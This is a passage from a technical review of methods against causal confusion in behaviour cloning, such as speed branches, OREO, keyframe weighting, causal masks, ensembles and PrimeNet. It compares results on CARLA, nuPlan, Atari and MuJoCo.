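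PlanTF also depended on adding random disturbances to the car's state during training and then recentring the scene on the car. With replayed traffic, the planner with state dropout scored 86.5 with this step and 77.3 without it. The step did little for planners that were given the past path, or velocity and acceleration without dropout. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the shortcut was the main problem for those planners. Their results also show that hiding the shortcut isn't enough by itself, because a policy still has to learn to recover from its errors.

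### What it costs to withhold speed

A policy that has no information about its speed can't distinguish a car approaching a stop line at 50 kilometres an hour, which needs to brake hard, from one creeping towards it, which needs to brake gently or not at all. Cheng and colleagues call their planner without velocity "fundamentally ambiguous", which fits its low open-loop score. In an example from Bansal and colleagues with the trail hidden, ChauffeurNet's prediction of the car's next position spreads out along the road because many speeds are possible.

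Controlled tests in recent driving models mostly remove past motion and speed altogether instead of dropping them at random. The most informative test is in *DriveMLP* (Canevaro, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026), which trained the same small network in two ways on nuPlan data. One policy was trained by cloning, and the other drove in simulation and was rewarded for staying close to the expert's recorded path and speed. Adding the car's own speed, acceleration, steering angle and turning rate to the inputs lowered the cloned policy's closed-loop score from 54.9 to 53.6, but raised the other policy's score from 78.8 to 90.4. The harm therefore comes from learning to use this information on recordings alone. Removing speed avoids the shortcut but also discards information that a policy trained on its own driving can use well.

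Horizon Robotics, a driving technology company, tested removing the car's current action from the input of a much larger model trained on about 35,000 hours of real driving (*EponaX*, 2026). Removal lowered the score on NAVSIM, a benchmark of short recorded scenes, from 90.7 to 90.2, but raised it from 39.1 to 40.8 on a harder version that adds simulated follow-up scenes with reactive traffic. These differences are small, but they follow the same pattern as the nuPlan results. On the road, the variant that received its current action tended to continue it. *Driving on Memory* (2026) suggests that removal might lower scores on recorded scenes because the car's recorded state can reveal that braking has already begun. In the road tests, the model still received three successive sets of camera images, so it could infer its own motion even after removal.

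Removing the car's own state from the model's input doesn't always help in closed-loop tests. *DiffE2E* (2025) found that doing so lowered driving scores in the CARLA simulator. *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* (2025) compromises by having one branch of the network plan from the scene alone, then combining the result with information about the car's state. The paper objects to dropout because it may make a large network harder to train on several tasks at once. This concern is reasonable for models that detect objects, predict traffic and plan together, but it needs a direct comparison to support it.

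### Keeping speed and predicting it from the image

Codevilla and colleagues tried a different approach in 2019. Their policy received one camera image, a navigation command such as "turn left", and the car's measured speed. They kept speed as an input because the policy needed it to learn when to accelerate or brake to reach a desired speed, although speed was also the cue that led to the inertia problem.

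One remedy is to add a *speed-prediction branch*. An image network turns the picture into 512 features. One part of the policy chooses the controls from these features and the measured speed, while the new branch predicts the car's speed from the features alone. Training minimises the errors of both, so the features must capture visual cues that go with speed, such as free road, curves and the colour of traffic lights.

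From a single image, the branch can only learn how fast the expert usually drives in such a scene, which is close to what the policy needs to know at a green light. With several frames, the network could measure speed from the movement between them, so the branch might no longer encourage it to learn the useful cues.

The next table gives the percentage of successful episodes on CARLA NoCrash without and with the branch. The two policies were otherwise the same, and both learned from ten hours of driving.

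| Test conditions | Empty town | Regular traffic | Dense traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training town and weather | 92 → 97 | 72 → 83 | 28 → 42 |
| New weather | 98 → 96 | 69 → 77 | 27 → 47 |
| New town | 60 → 66 | 42 → 49 | 12 → 23 |
| New town and weather | 66 → 90 | 54 → 56 | 13 → 24 |

The success rate rose in eleven of the twelve settings. This consistency is more convincing than the size of any one gain, because results vary a lot between training runs. Codevilla and colleagues trained the policy with the branch twelve times and estimated the variation in success rate at 4% in the empty town, 12% in regular traffic and 38% in dense traffic. The table mostly reflects repeated test drives, so it doesn't capture the variation between training runs.

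The branch reduces inertia but doesn't remove its cause. The part of the policy that chooses the controls still receives the measured speed, so it can learn that stopped cars stay stopped. In the new town and weather with no traffic, the policy with the branch ran out of time in 4% of episodes after training on ten hours of driving, but in 42% after training on a hundred.

### When the cue is spread across the image

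ChauffeurNet's trail of past positions and a measured speed are separate inputs, so they are easy to hide during training. Wen and colleagues argued in 2020 that dropout suits such inputs. They attributed its poor results on their own robot tasks to the fact that the previous action has to be inferred from many values in past observations.

A simple calculation supports Wen and colleagues. Their version of the method used an ordinary dropout layer, which zeroes individual values. If ten values each reveal the previous action and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, all ten are dropped in only about one example in a thousand. The shortcut remains available almost all the time, while the missing values make it harder to estimate useful velocities. Hiding the whole past frame would reliably remove the cue, but it would also hide how other cars are moving. Their result is therefore evidence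 against dropping scattered values, but weaker evidence about ChauffeurNet's method of hiding an entire channel.

*Object-Aware Regularization for Addressing Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2021) introduces OREO, a method for dropping a cue that covers many pixels. OREO first trains an image compressor called a vector-quantised variational autoencoder. The compressor divides each image into a grid, gives each cell one of 512 learned codes, and learns to rebuild the image from those codes. Cells that show similar things, such as the paddles in the video game Pong, tend to receive the same or similar codes.

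OREO then trains the policy with a network f that starts as a copy of the compressor's encoder. For each training image, it drops each code with a probability of 50% and sets every cell with a dropped code to zero. The training loss is

−log π(aₜ | f(sₜ) ⊙ Mₜ)

where sₜ is the image and the mask Mₜ is 0 for dropped cells and 1 for the rest. The symbol ⊙ means that the network multiplies each cell's features by its mask value. The method doubles the features that remain, to keep their average size unchanged. An object whose cells share a code thus disappears all at once, and the designer doesn't have to specify in advance which object is the nuisance.

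The main test used 27 Atari games with the previous action printed as a number in the corner of the screen. Each policy received a single frame. The scores below are scaled so that 0 is random play and 100 is human performance. DropBlock is a form of dropout that removes square patches of features.

| Test | Plain cloning | Ordinary dropout | DropBlock | OREO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous action printed, mean | 73.2 | 79.0 | 91.7 | 105.6 |
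| Previous action printed, median | 44.1 | 47.4 | 49.8 | 51.2 |
| Original screen, mean | 82.0 | 91.5 | 99.0 | 114.9 |
| Original screen, median | 46.7 | 53.3 | 47.7 | 53.6 |

OREO had the best mean and median in both versions, but its lead was much smaller in the median. A few games with very high scores can raise the mean.

The results don't show that OREO works by suppressing the previous action. Printing that action on the screen lowered the mean score by 8.8 points for plain cloning and 9.3 for OREO, and OREO scored about 33 points higher than plain cloning with or without it. The paper attributes the gain on the original games to shortcuts that occur naturally, such as the score display in Pong. Those shortcuts could be part of the explanation, but OREO may also simply be a good general defence against overfitting. The paper's images of network activity are consistent with either explanation.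 In the racing game Enduro, the cloned policy's features concentrated on a small area around its own car and the scoreboard, while OREO's also covered approaching cars.

In CARLA, policies learned from 150 demonstrations with daytime images. OREO raised the success rate from 43% to 70% on routes with one turn, and from 18% to 30% on longer routes with moving obstacles. Ordinary dropout reached 59% and 26%. The four-point gap between OREO and dropout on the longer routes is smaller than the spread between runs, and success rates don't show how many failures came from copying.

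The test most relevant to policies that use history was run on eight of the games, with four frames as input instead of one. OREO dropped the same codes from all four frames and scored a mean of 87.4, compared with 62.3 for plain cloning. With a single frame, OREO averaged 100.1 on the same games and plain cloning averaged 70.8. OREO outperformed plain cloning in both settings, but adding past frames still lowered its average score.

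## Giving more weight to the moments when the expert changes action

Unlike dropout, which changes what a policy receives during training, keyframe weighting changes only how much each recorded frame counts. Wen and colleagues attribute the copying problem to how rarely the training data contains changepoints, the frames where the expert changes action. They proposed keyframe weighting in 2021, along with a way to find these frames automatically.

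### When copying gives the lower loss

Let ε be the share of changepoints in the recordings. Suppose, for simplicity, that a copying policy has a squared error of 1 at every changepoint and 0 on every other frame. Its average error is then ε. Among all the policies that the network can represent, take the one that would earn the most reward in control, and let m be its average squared error on the recordings. Cloning compares only these averages, so it ranks copying above the better policy whenever

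m > ε

The better policy's error is rarely zero. Demonstrations contain noise, the network may be unable to reproduce the expert exactly, and a policy can earn a high reward without matching every action.

For example, over 100 frames with one changepoint, copying has an average squared error of 0.01. A good policy with a squared error of 0.03 on every frame has three times the loss, so cloning favours copying.

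The condition also suggests that copying is most likely when the expert is steady, which lowers ε, and when the task is hard, such as driving from camera images, which raises m. Adding more recordings of the same kind changes neither ε nor m.

Wen and colleagues call the argument "not fully rigorous or comprehensive". The argument compares copying with only one alternative, the policy with the highest reward. Other policies might have a lower error than copying and also drive better. One candidate, which repeats the last action unless the light has just changed, would be right on all 100 frames. The argument also assumes that training finds the copying rule easily, which is plausible because the rule is simple.

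### From prediction errors to weights

If copying wins because changepoints are rare, counting them more heavily should make it lose. The method has four steps:

1. Train a small network ψ to predict the expert's next action from the expert's past actions alone, without any images.
2. Compute this network's squared error on every frame, which Wen and colleagues call the *action prediction error* (APE).
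3. Convert each frame's APE into a weight, with larger errors giving larger weights.
4. Train the real policy on its usual observations, multiplying its error on each frame by that frame's weight.

In symbols, the second and fourth steps are

APEₜ = (ψ(aₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₂, …) − aₜ)²

minimise Σₜ f(APEₜ)·(π(oₜ, oₜ₋₁, …) − aₜ)²

where f is the weighting function. Because ψ receives only past actions, it is the best copying policy that the data allow, and its errors mark the frames where copying fails. For small datasets, the paper suggests computing the errors on recordings that ψ did not train on, since ψ could otherwise memorise the changepoints. The first three steps took less than 15 minutes on the largest dataset, and the finished policy runs exactly as a plain history policy does.

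The paper tests two weighting functions. The *step function* gives a fixed weight W to the frames with the highest APE and a weight of 1 to the rest. The *softmax function* lets the weight grow smoothly with the error, within each training batch:

wᵢ = exp(τ·APEᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(τ·APEⱼ)

The published values of τ, 0.1 and 0.2, seem too small for this formula. With τ at 0.2, a frame with an APE of 1 would get only 22% more weight than a frame with an APE of 0. The code may divide by τ instead, as is usual for a temperature, which would give the first frame about 150 times the weight of the second.

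In the 100-frame example, a weight of 5 on the changepoint raises the total weight to 104. Copying now costs 5/104, or about 0.048, while the good policy still costs 0.03, so copying loses. In general, copying loses once

W > m(1 − ε) / (ε(1 − m))

which is about 3.1 in this example. For the car at the traffic light, with one changepoint in 399 frames and a policy that misreads the light 2% of the time, the weight would have to exceed 8.

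These figures assume that only true changepoints receive the extra weight. In their driving tests, Wen and colleagues gave a weight of 5 to the top 10% of frames. In the 100-frame example, nine ordinary frames would also get the higher weight, and the weighted loss from copying would be 5/140, or about 0.036, which is still slightly worse than the alternative. In the traffic light example, copying would still do better than the alternative, so the published setting does not guarantee that a policy won't copy where changepoints are very rare.

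The choice between the two functions mattered on three MuJoCo tasks with image input:

| Weighting | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Walker2D |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 740 | 615 | 614 |
| Step function | 905 | 470 | 654 |
| Softmax function | 951 | 819 | 769 |

The softmax function earned the highest reward on all three tasks. The step function did worse than plain cloning on HalfCheetah, although its runs there varied widely. Softmax also has only one setting to tune, compared with two for the step function.

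Tuning has the same drawback as with PALR, because Wen and colleagues chose the settings by running trained policies in the simulator. But the method seems to tolerate small changes in the weight. In CARLA, weights of 4, 5 and 6 gave success rates of 41.9%, 43.4% and 41.3%.

### Other ways to choose the frames

Giving rare examples more weight is a standard technique in machine learning, so the gain might have come from any sensible rebalancing. Wen and colleagues tested this by replacing APE with three other ways of setting the weights:

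- *Bayesian changepoint detection* is a general statistical method for finding the moments when the behaviour of a time series changes.
- *Action-frequency weighting* sorts the expert's actions into six clusters, meant to correspond to manoeuvres such as turning left or slowing down, and gives frames in smaller clusters more weight.
- *Boosting* trains a policy, raises the weight of the frames on which it made large errors, and repeats.

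The test used the dense-traffic routes of CARLA NoCrash. Each policy received the current frame and six past ones, and already had Codevilla's speed-prediction branch. The results are averages over three trained policies, each tested three times on 100 episodes.

| Weighting | Success, speed given (%) | Collisions per 100 episodes, speed given | Average speed, speed given (km/h) | Success, speed withheld (%) |
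|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.0 | 52.1 | 11.8 | 25.7 |
| APE, step function | 43.4 | 42.6 | 14.9 | 36.8 |
| Bayesian changepoint detection | 28.7 | 36.7 | 10.1 | 20.0 |
| Action frequency | 20.3 | 26.0 | 9.2 | 14.7 |
| Boosting | 3.0 | 19.3 | 1.9 | 10.0 |

Only weighting by APE beat plain cloning. The other three methods led to fewer collisions when speed was an input, but mainly because their cars often made little progress. An episode that ends in neither success nor a collision has run out of time. With boosting, at least 77 of 100 episodes ran out of time, compared with about 15 for plain cloning.

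The paper doesn't establish why the alternatives failed, but their definitions suggest reasons. Action-frequency weighting favours rare actions, which need not be changes of action. For example, every frame in the middle of a long left turn gets a high weight, though copying the previous action predicts nearly all of them correctly. Boosting favours frames that are hard for any reason, including those that no policy could predict. A general changepoint detector is closer to the aim, but it doesn't directly identify what a copying policy would get wrong.

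By the same arithmetic, with speed given, weighting by APE reduced collisions by about 10 per 100 episodes and raised successes by about the same number, while timeouts barely changed. Surprisingly, the gain therefore seems to come from cars that brake or steer in time, rather than from cars that start moving again. The weighting only brought the history policy level with a single-frame policy, which succeeded in 42.7% of episodes.

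The clearest sign that weighting reduces inertia comes from a toy simulation of a car on a straight road with one traffic light. Without weighting, history policies sometimes stopped at an arbitrary place and never restarted. Wen and colleagues report that weighting removed these failures. The task was easy, so the average success rate rose only from 95.1% to 97.8%.

### Errors at changepoints and elsewhere

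If the method works as intended, it should reduce errors at changepoints, though it may increase them on other frames. The next table gives the policies' errors on held-out CARLA recordings, multiplied by 100. Changepoints here are the 10% of frames with the highest APE.

| Policy | Changepoints | Other frames | All frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Speed given* | | | |
| Single-frame | 4.22 | 1.16 | 1.46 |
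| History, unweighted | 4.81 | 1.02 | 1.40 |
| History, weighted | 3.73 | 1.29 | 1.54 |
| *Speed withheld* | | | |
| Single-frame | 11.06 | 4.32 | 4.99 |
| History, unweighted | 7.59 | 1.44 | 2.06 |
| History, weighted | 4.13 | 1.20 | 1.49 |

When the policies were given speed as an input, the results matched the theory well. Adding past frames made the policy worse at changepoints and better elsewhere, as expected if it was copying past actions. Giving changepoints more weight reversed both effects. The weighted policy had the highest overall error of the three policies but a much higher success rate than the unweighted history policy.

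When speed was withheld, the weighted policy was better on both kinds of frame. Its unweighted error on the training data was also lower, at 1.67 against 2.17 for plain cloning, although plain cloning directly minimises that error. This surprised Wen and colleagues, who suggest that rebalancing may help training avoid a shortcut.

That result limits how much the condition m > ε can explain. Under that condition, cloning copies because copying has the lower loss. But in this setting the network could represent a policy with a lower loss than the one cloning found, so the loss doesn't explain the copying. Training probably settled on copying early and then failed to move away from it. Weighting would still help in that case, because it raises the loss from copying from the start, but the problem would come from the training process as much as from the makeup of the data.

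The benefit also held when the policies drove. Because CARLA's expert is a program, Wen and colleagues could compute what it would have done in the situations each policy reached. Weighting lowered the policy's error in those situations from 0.11 to 0.07 when the policy was given the speed, and from 0.40 to 0.16 when it was not.

### When the weights do harm

Nearly equal weights barely change the policy, and very unequal weights make it worse at ordinary driving. With a high W in the step function, some of the trained cars in CARLA couldn't stay in their lane. A weight of 5 on a tenth of the frames gives those frames 36% of the total weight. A weight of 100 would give them 92%, leaving only 8% for the remaining frames, which contain almost all of the small corrections that keep a car in its lane.

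Noisy labels are a second danger. If a sensor fault records one frame of braking during steady driving, past actions can't predict that frame, so it gets a high APE and a high weight. A rule that copies the previous action would also be wrong on the next frame, when the label returns to normal. A single bad label can therefore produce two apparent changepoints, while a real change of action produces one. Wen and colleagues raise the problem of noise but didn't encounter it in their experiments, where the experts were programs and trained policies. Noise could matter more in real data from human drivers, who make small corrections and hesitate for reasons that no camera records.

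Weighting also reduces one kind of mistake but increases another. In the traffic light example, when the light looks green to the stopped car, it is still red about six times in seven, so plain cloning keeps braking. A weight above about 6 on the changepoint makes throttle the better prediction, so the car pulls away when the light changes, but also whenever it mistakes red for green. Better perception would reduce both mistakes, but weighting can only encourage the network to learn it.

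Finally, weighting leaves the past action available to the policy. Chuang and colleagues object to weighting for this reason and prefer to block that information inside the network.

### Later results in driving

Two later papers on CARLA reach opposite conclusions about action-frequency weighting. In *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets*, Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues (2024) trained a network that chooses among eight target speeds. The original training loss weighted rarer speeds more heavily, from 0.29 for stopping to 4.76 for 16 metres per second. Removing these weights raised the driving score from 82 to 85 out of 100. This score multiplies the share of the route completed by a penalty for infractions. They argue that stopping, the most common target, includes both long waits at red lights and the brief braking that prevents a collision. With a low weight on the whole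 class, the network incurs little loss for missing the brief braking.

In contrast, Antonelo, Couto and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Behavior Cloning from Few Demonstrations for Autonomous Driving*, found that rarity weights transformed their policy. They estimated how densely the expert's actions cluster around each combination of steering and acceleration, then weighted each frame by the inverse of that density. The policy received a drawn top-down view, three past states of the traffic lights, its speed and its own previous action, so it had every opportunity to copy. After training on eight routes in one simulated town, the results in a second town were:

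| Policy | Driving score | Route completed (%) | Red lights run per km |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain cloning | 34 | 53 | 3.08 |
| Weighted cloning | 98 | 100 | 0 |

The most likely explanation for these differing findings is that rarity weights help when rare actions happen to mark changepoints. In Antonelo and colleagues' recordings, the rarest action was the burst of acceleration just after a light turned green, which is the frame that a policy copying its past actions misses. In Zimmerlin and colleagues' recordings, the crucial braking looked the same as routine waiting. The towns in the first study also had no pedestrians or other vehicles, so there was little sudden braking to learn. That study doesn't compare its weights with APE.

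Zimmerlin and colleagues replaced the weights with a filter that is much closer to keyframe weighting. It keeps every frame in which the target speed changes by more than 0.1 metres per second from the previous frame, or the direction of the planned path changes by more than half a degree. These frames make up about 40% of the data. The filter also keeps a random 14% of the rest, so a frame with a change is about seven times as likely to be kept as one without. On average, this has the same effect as a weight of 7. Unlike APE, the filter also keeps changes that could be predicted from past actions, such as those in the middle of smooth braking.

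The filter removed 49% of the frames, and the team doubled the number of passes through the data to compensate. The score on the secret test routes of the CARLA Leaderboard, the simulator's official competition, rose from 5.2 to 5.6. That difference is too small to count as a gain, because *SimLingo* (2025), which describes another driving model, reports scores from 5.3 to 6.9 for three submissions with the same settings. The result does show that half the frames were enough to reach a similar score.

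*SimLingo* draws its training examples from groups of interesting frames, including one for starting from a stop and others for strong acceleration or braking. Another group samples the whole dataset to keep some uneventful driving. The paper gives efficiency as the reason, because models learned straight driving in the first few passes and wasted computation on it afterwards. It doesn't give copying as a reason, although the sampling favours many of the same frames as keyframe weighting.

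The most detailed recent version, *RedLight-VLA* (Sudhakar, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026), uses real driving data. It trains a model that combines camera images, past motion and a small language model to predict the car's path over the next five seconds. Hard braking occurs in about 1.5% of the frames and launching from rest in about 2.8%. The paper describes a familiar failure in which the car "stops well but cannot resume". During training, frames get up to 15 times the normal weight if the expert then brakes, launches or otherwise markedly changes speed.

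This rule selects different frames from APE. A frame of a car waiting at a red light can qualify several seconds before the car moves, because the launch falls within the next five seconds. The model then gets extra training on predicting the launch while the light is still red, when it may have no way of foreseeing it.

With weighting alone, the average distance from the recorded path over three seconds fell from 27.4 to 26.4 centimetres near traffic lights and stop lines, and from 26.8 to 25.9 elsewhere. These gains are small and about the same in both places. They come from open-loop tests, which are a poor guide to whether a policy is copying its past actions. Sudhakar and colleagues also measured how often the predicted path crossed a stop line at red or stopped at green, but not for the model with weighting alone, so their results don't show whether weighting helps a real car to pull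 away.

Multiplying errors by weights above 1 increases the whole loss, which can act like a higher learning rate and upset the loss's balance with other training terms. Sudhakar and colleagues rescale the weights to average 1 in each batch, a refinement that also applies to other weighting schemes. This makes the comparison with an unweighted model fairer, because only the relative weight of each error changes.

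### Robot manipulation

Robot arms present a similar imbalance, with long smooth movements between brief moments of grasping or release. Several 2026 papers emphasise those moments in training:

- *KEMO* (2026) multiplies the loss on all frames within a fixed distance of a keyframe and divides by the sum of the weights.
- *DAM-VLA* (2026) raises the weights around the moments when the gripper opens or closes, using a lopsided bell curve instead of a step.
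- *FrameSkip* (2026) leaves the loss unchanged and removes frames in which little happens, while preserving gripper transitions.
- *Beyond State-as-Action* (2026) gives every frame a fixed weight of at least 1 and doesn't rescale, so its overall loss grows as well.

*KEMO* and *FrameSkip* emphasize these moments for different reasons than Wen and colleagues do. *KEMO* argues that a wrong action at the transition between two stages of a task spoils all the later stages, which would be true even if the policy had no tendency to copy. *FrameSkip* argues that when training time is limited, the many uninformative frames dilute the few decisive ones. Success with these methods is therefore weak evidence about copying, especially since many robot policies still receive only the current observation. A gripper closing is also easy to detect in a recording, whereas driving has no such signal for the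 moment when a driver notices a pedestrian, so APE infers that moment from the actions themselves.

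## Combining policies that see different inputs: ensembles, single-frame priming and residual prediction

Erasure, dropout and keyframe weighting all train one network that receives the scene and the past together. Other methods split the inputs, so that one part of the policy must choose an action without the past or with only a filtered version of it. The designer then combines the parts by selecting one policy, averaging several, or feeding the output of one network into another.

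### One network for every subset of inputs

In 2019, de Haan and colleagues proposed training a policy for every possible set of causes and then finding out which one works. If an observation is a list of n numbers, each number either influences the expert's action or is a nuisance variable, so there are 2ⁿ possible sets. De Haan and colleagues call each set a causal graph and write it as a mask G of ones and zeros. Training 2ⁿ separate networks is rarely possible, so one network f represents them all:

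π_G(X) = f(X ⊙ G, G)

The network receives the mask and the observation X, with the excluded numbers set to zero. Each training example gets a new random mask, so the network learns to predict the expert's action from any subset of the inputs.

This is almost the same as training with input dropout, but the two methods differ once the policy is in control. A policy trained with dropout then receives every input, including the previous action, and even an ideal learner would copy that action. De Haan and colleagues instead choose one mask and keep it, so the policy can't copy the previous action if the mask excludes it.

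The recordings alone can't identify the right mask. In MountainCar, a simple task in which an underpowered car has to climb out of a valley, the two true causes carried 0.38 and 0.71 bits of information about the expert's action, and the nuisance variable carried 0.65. A standard causal test asks how much information remains once the previous state and action are known. All three figures then fell below 0.03 bits, and the nuisance variable had the highest. The test fails because the simulator computes each state from the previous state and action, so the current state adds almost nothing new. De Haan and colleagues therefore gather more evidence in one of two ways:

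- *Acting.* The program samples a mask, runs its policy for an episode and records the total reward. A linear regression estimates how much each input contributes to the reward, and later samples favour the inputs that help.
- *Asking the expert.* The program finds situations where policies with different masks disagree most, asks the expert what to do there, and chooses the mask that best fits the answers.

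They tested the method on MountainCar, Hopper and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. They created the nuisance in each task by adding the previous action to the inputs or printing it on the screen. On MountainCar and Hopper, tens of episodes of acting were enough to find the correct mask and bring the reward close to that of a policy trained without the nuisance. Acting also improved the reward on all three Atari games. Dropout helped on MountainCar, Hopper and UpNDown, but less on the first two.

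Asking the expert worked on MountainCar and Hopper with far fewer labels than DAgger, which needed hundreds on MountainCar and tens of thousands on Hopper to reach similar rewards. Asking the expert didn't work on Atari. De Haan and colleagues suggest that agreement with the expert is an imperfect substitute for reward.

### Why the search is hard to extend to driving

The number of masks doubles with each added feature. The 30 image features needed for Pong give about a billion masks, and the 50 needed for UpNDown give about 10¹⁵. Samsami, Bahari and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Imitative Model for Autonomous Driving*, object that this growth makes the method impractical for driving. The objection is partly right, but the regression doesn't have to try every mask because it needs only one weight per input, plus a constant. However, it assumes that each input contributes to the reward independently.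 If two inputs both reveal the previous action, removing either one changes little, and the regression may keep both.

Masks also work better when each number describes one thing. For the Atari games, de Haan and colleagues first compressed each image with a β-variational autoencoder (β-VAE), a network whose training encourages each output number to capture a separate feature of the image. Using these fixed features already lowered the reward somewhat. To test how much separation matters, they rotated the three inputs of MountainCar so that each mixed causes with nuisance variables. The reward fell from −137 to −145 when the method selected a mask by acting, and from −140 to −165 when it asked the expert.

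This problem is harder with a history of camera frames, because the same past pixels show both how other cars are moving and what the policy's own car just did. A mask over frames or pixels can't keep one and remove the other, so the method would first need features that separate them.

*Object-Aware Regularization for Addressing Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, which introduced the object-dropping method OREO, tested the masked policies on 27 Atari games without letting them interact with the environment. Their median score was 36.2, compared with 44.1 for plain cloning, and the mean scores were almost equal. This shows that training with masks isn't enough by itself, but it isn't a fair test of the full method because it leaves out the evidence needed to select a mask.

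Samsami and colleagues replace the search with a statistical test. They compress a drawing of nearby vehicles into 128 features and keep those whose past values help predict the car's speed. Only two features passed, both related to the car in front. A small network predicts the desired speed from these two features, while a separate planner chooses the path. With the planner alone, 40% of tasks in the CARLA town that supplied the training data failed because the car stayed still. Adding the network reduced this to 6%.

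Selecting causes probably didn't reduce inertia, because a version that used all 128 features got stuck in only 4% of tasks. A more likely reason for the reduction is that the speed predictor worked from a drawing of other vehicles and didn't receive the car's own speed directly. Separating the features did matter, since the car got stuck in 77% of tasks when an ordinary autoencoder replaced the β-VAE.

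### Averaging policies with the same inputs

An ensemble trains several policies and combines their outputs, usually by averaging. If the members have the same inputs and recordings, and differ only in their random starting weights or the order of the data, averaging removes only the errors that differ between them. Suppose each member's error is a shared part b plus an independent part with mean zero and variance v. The expected squared error of the average of k members is

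b² + v/k

Now suppose a car is standing at a light that has just turned green. The correct output is 1, but all five members copy the previous braking action and output about 0, with a variance of 0.04. The expected squared error is 1.04 for one member and 1.008 for the average of five, and it would still be about 1 for the average of a thousand.

All members of the ensemble are likely to share this fault. In 2021, Wen and colleagues derived a condition under which cloning favors copying. It depends on how often the expert changes action and how well the network can fit the expert. Neither changes with the random seed, so if the condition holds for one member, it holds for all of them.

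Agreement between such members is therefore not evidence of safety. Engineers sometimes use disagreement in an ensemble as a warning that a situation is unfamiliar, but the five copying policies agree almost perfectly at the green light, so there would be no warning when the car fails to move. Disagreement is more informative in the method of de Haan and colleagues because their policies use different inputs.

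Ensembles are useful against other faults, such as noise in the demonstrations. *Restoring Noisy Demonstration for Imitation Learning With Diffusion Models* (2025) found that an ensemble of five cloned policies, trained on the same recordings in different orders, beat a single policy on all four simulated tasks tested. Members' errors are more likely to differ when the demonstrations are noisy.

Samsami and colleagues tested ensembles against inertia more directly. They compared the Deep Imitative Model, a single model that plans a path by estimating what an expert would do, with Robust Imitative Planning, which uses an ensemble of such models. They counted a failure as inertia if the car was nearly stationary for at least 15 seconds before time ran out.

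| Planner | Stuck, training town (%) | Stuck, second town (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Single model | 40 | 30 |
| Ensemble | 42 | 43 |

As expected from the argument, the ensemble didn't reduce inertia in either town. But this is only one comparison, and the ensemble planner accounts for its own uncertainty instead of simply averaging actions.

### Averaging single-frame and history policies

Averaging is more likely to reduce copying when the members have different inputs, because a single-frame policy can't easily infer past actions to copy. *Fighting Fire with Fire* (Wen, Qian and colleagues, 2022) tested this with a baseline called Average-Ensemble. It trained a single-frame policy and a history policy separately, then averaged their actions with equal weight at every step of a rollout.

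At the green light, whether the car starts depends on how strongly the two policies disagree. In the driving tests, positive numbers mean throttle and negative numbers mean brake. If the single-frame policy outputs 0.75 and the history policy outputs 0, the average is 0.375 and the car may start to move. Once it moves, the history policy has moving frames to copy from and may also press the throttle. But if the history policy outputs −0.75, the average is zero and the car stays still. The average also includes half of every error the single-frame policy makes from not knowing the car's speed.

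On MuJoCo tasks, the policies received two frames of joint positions and velocities, with random noise added to the velocities. The table gives the average reward and standard deviation over three training runs.

| Method | Ant | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|
| Single-frame policy | 4198 ± 433 | 489 ± 77 |
| History policy | 2922 ± 1266 | 639 ± 121 |
| Average of the two | 4659 ± 396 | 729 ± 50 |
| PrimeNet | 4798 ± 304 | 1448 ± 74 |
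| 2020 adversary | 3727 ± 926 | 1148 ± 81 |
| Keyframe weighting | 2930 ± 1321 | 1062 ± 127 |
| History dropout | 4069 ± 517 | 1215 ± 70 |
| DAgger | 4097 ± 418 | 1842 ± 10 |

The average of the two policies scored higher than either policy alone on both tasks. On Ant, it matched PrimeNet, the paper's own method, to within the spread between runs. On HalfCheetah, it scored only slightly higher than the history policy and about half as high as PrimeNet. The test design may partly explain the Ant result. Each frame included noisy velocities, so the single-frame policy was less handicapped than in the 2020 tests, which hid velocities completely.

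### PrimeNet: starting from the newest frame

PrimeNet also uses a single-frame policy, but lets a second network learn how to combine its output with the history. The first network, g, computes a rough action ζ from the newest frame. The second, f, receives ζ and the full history, and chooses the final action:

ζ = g(oₜ)

âₜ = f(oₜ, oₜ₋₁, …, ζ)

Training pushes both outputs toward the expert's action. A *stop-gradient* between the networks keeps errors in the final action from changing g. Without it, training could change the rough action to suit whatever shortcut f had found.

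Any benefit from ζ has to come from how training proceeds, because the second network already receives the newest frame and ζ gives it no new information. The network could still ignore ζ and copy the past action. Wen and colleagues argue that neural networks first learn functions that are simple in terms of their inputs, especially linear ones. To copy from images, the network has to infer the last action from differences between frames. Using ζ is much easier, because ζ already provides a rough action that the network only has to pass on. PrimeNet therefore gives the network a shortcut that is simpler than copying and closer to the correct action.

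The theoretical result concerns two functions that both fit the training data but differ outside it, only one of which is linear in the inputs. Under certain conditions, at some point in training, the network matches the linear function on new data too.

The theorem applies only to a wide two-layer network, approximated by a simpler mathematical model, at a particular point in training. It also assumes that training and test inputs have the same covariance, which is unlikely once a policy's own actions affect what it sees. The driving networks were much deeper, and the team trained them until their error stopped improving. The theorem therefore makes the explanation plausible but doesn't establish it for these policies.

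The argument also depends on copying being harder than using ζ, which is reasonable for camera images. But if the previous action is itself an input, as it was for Lee's drone policy, copying is linear too, so simplicity is no reason to expect training to use ζ instead.

### The one-dimensional test

Wen and colleagues tested the idea directly in a small regression experiment. They generated 1,000 examples with x between 0 and 1 from the curve 1.5x⁵ + 2x, plus some noise. The curve 1.5x⁴ + 2x fits almost as well on this interval, but the two curves separate between 1 and 2. The team trained a two-layer network on x and an extra input ζ, then measured its root-mean-square error against both curves between 1 and 2.

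| Extra input ζ | Error against the x⁵ curve | Error against the x⁴ curve |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18.13 | 8.84 |
| x⁴ | 9.06 | 0.26 |
| x⁵ | 0.24 | 9.08 |

The extra input determined which curve the network followed outside its training range, even though x⁴ and x⁵ add no information to x. The labels always came from the x⁵ curve, but a network given x⁴ fitted the training data almost as well and then followed the wrong curve outside that range. Priming therefore steers the network towards the curve that the extra input suggests, whether or not that curve is correct.

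In driving, this makes the choice of the newest frame matter a lot. The frame gives a good hint if it shows a green light, but a bad one if a parked van hides a pedestrian, which the second network has to learn to correct using earlier frames. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that a poor choice of input for the first network can reduce performance.

### What PrimeNet needs

The ablations used the dense-traffic routes of CARLA NoCrash, with seven frames of history and no speed input. The most useful comparison varies each network's input, with the second network also receiving ζ in every case.

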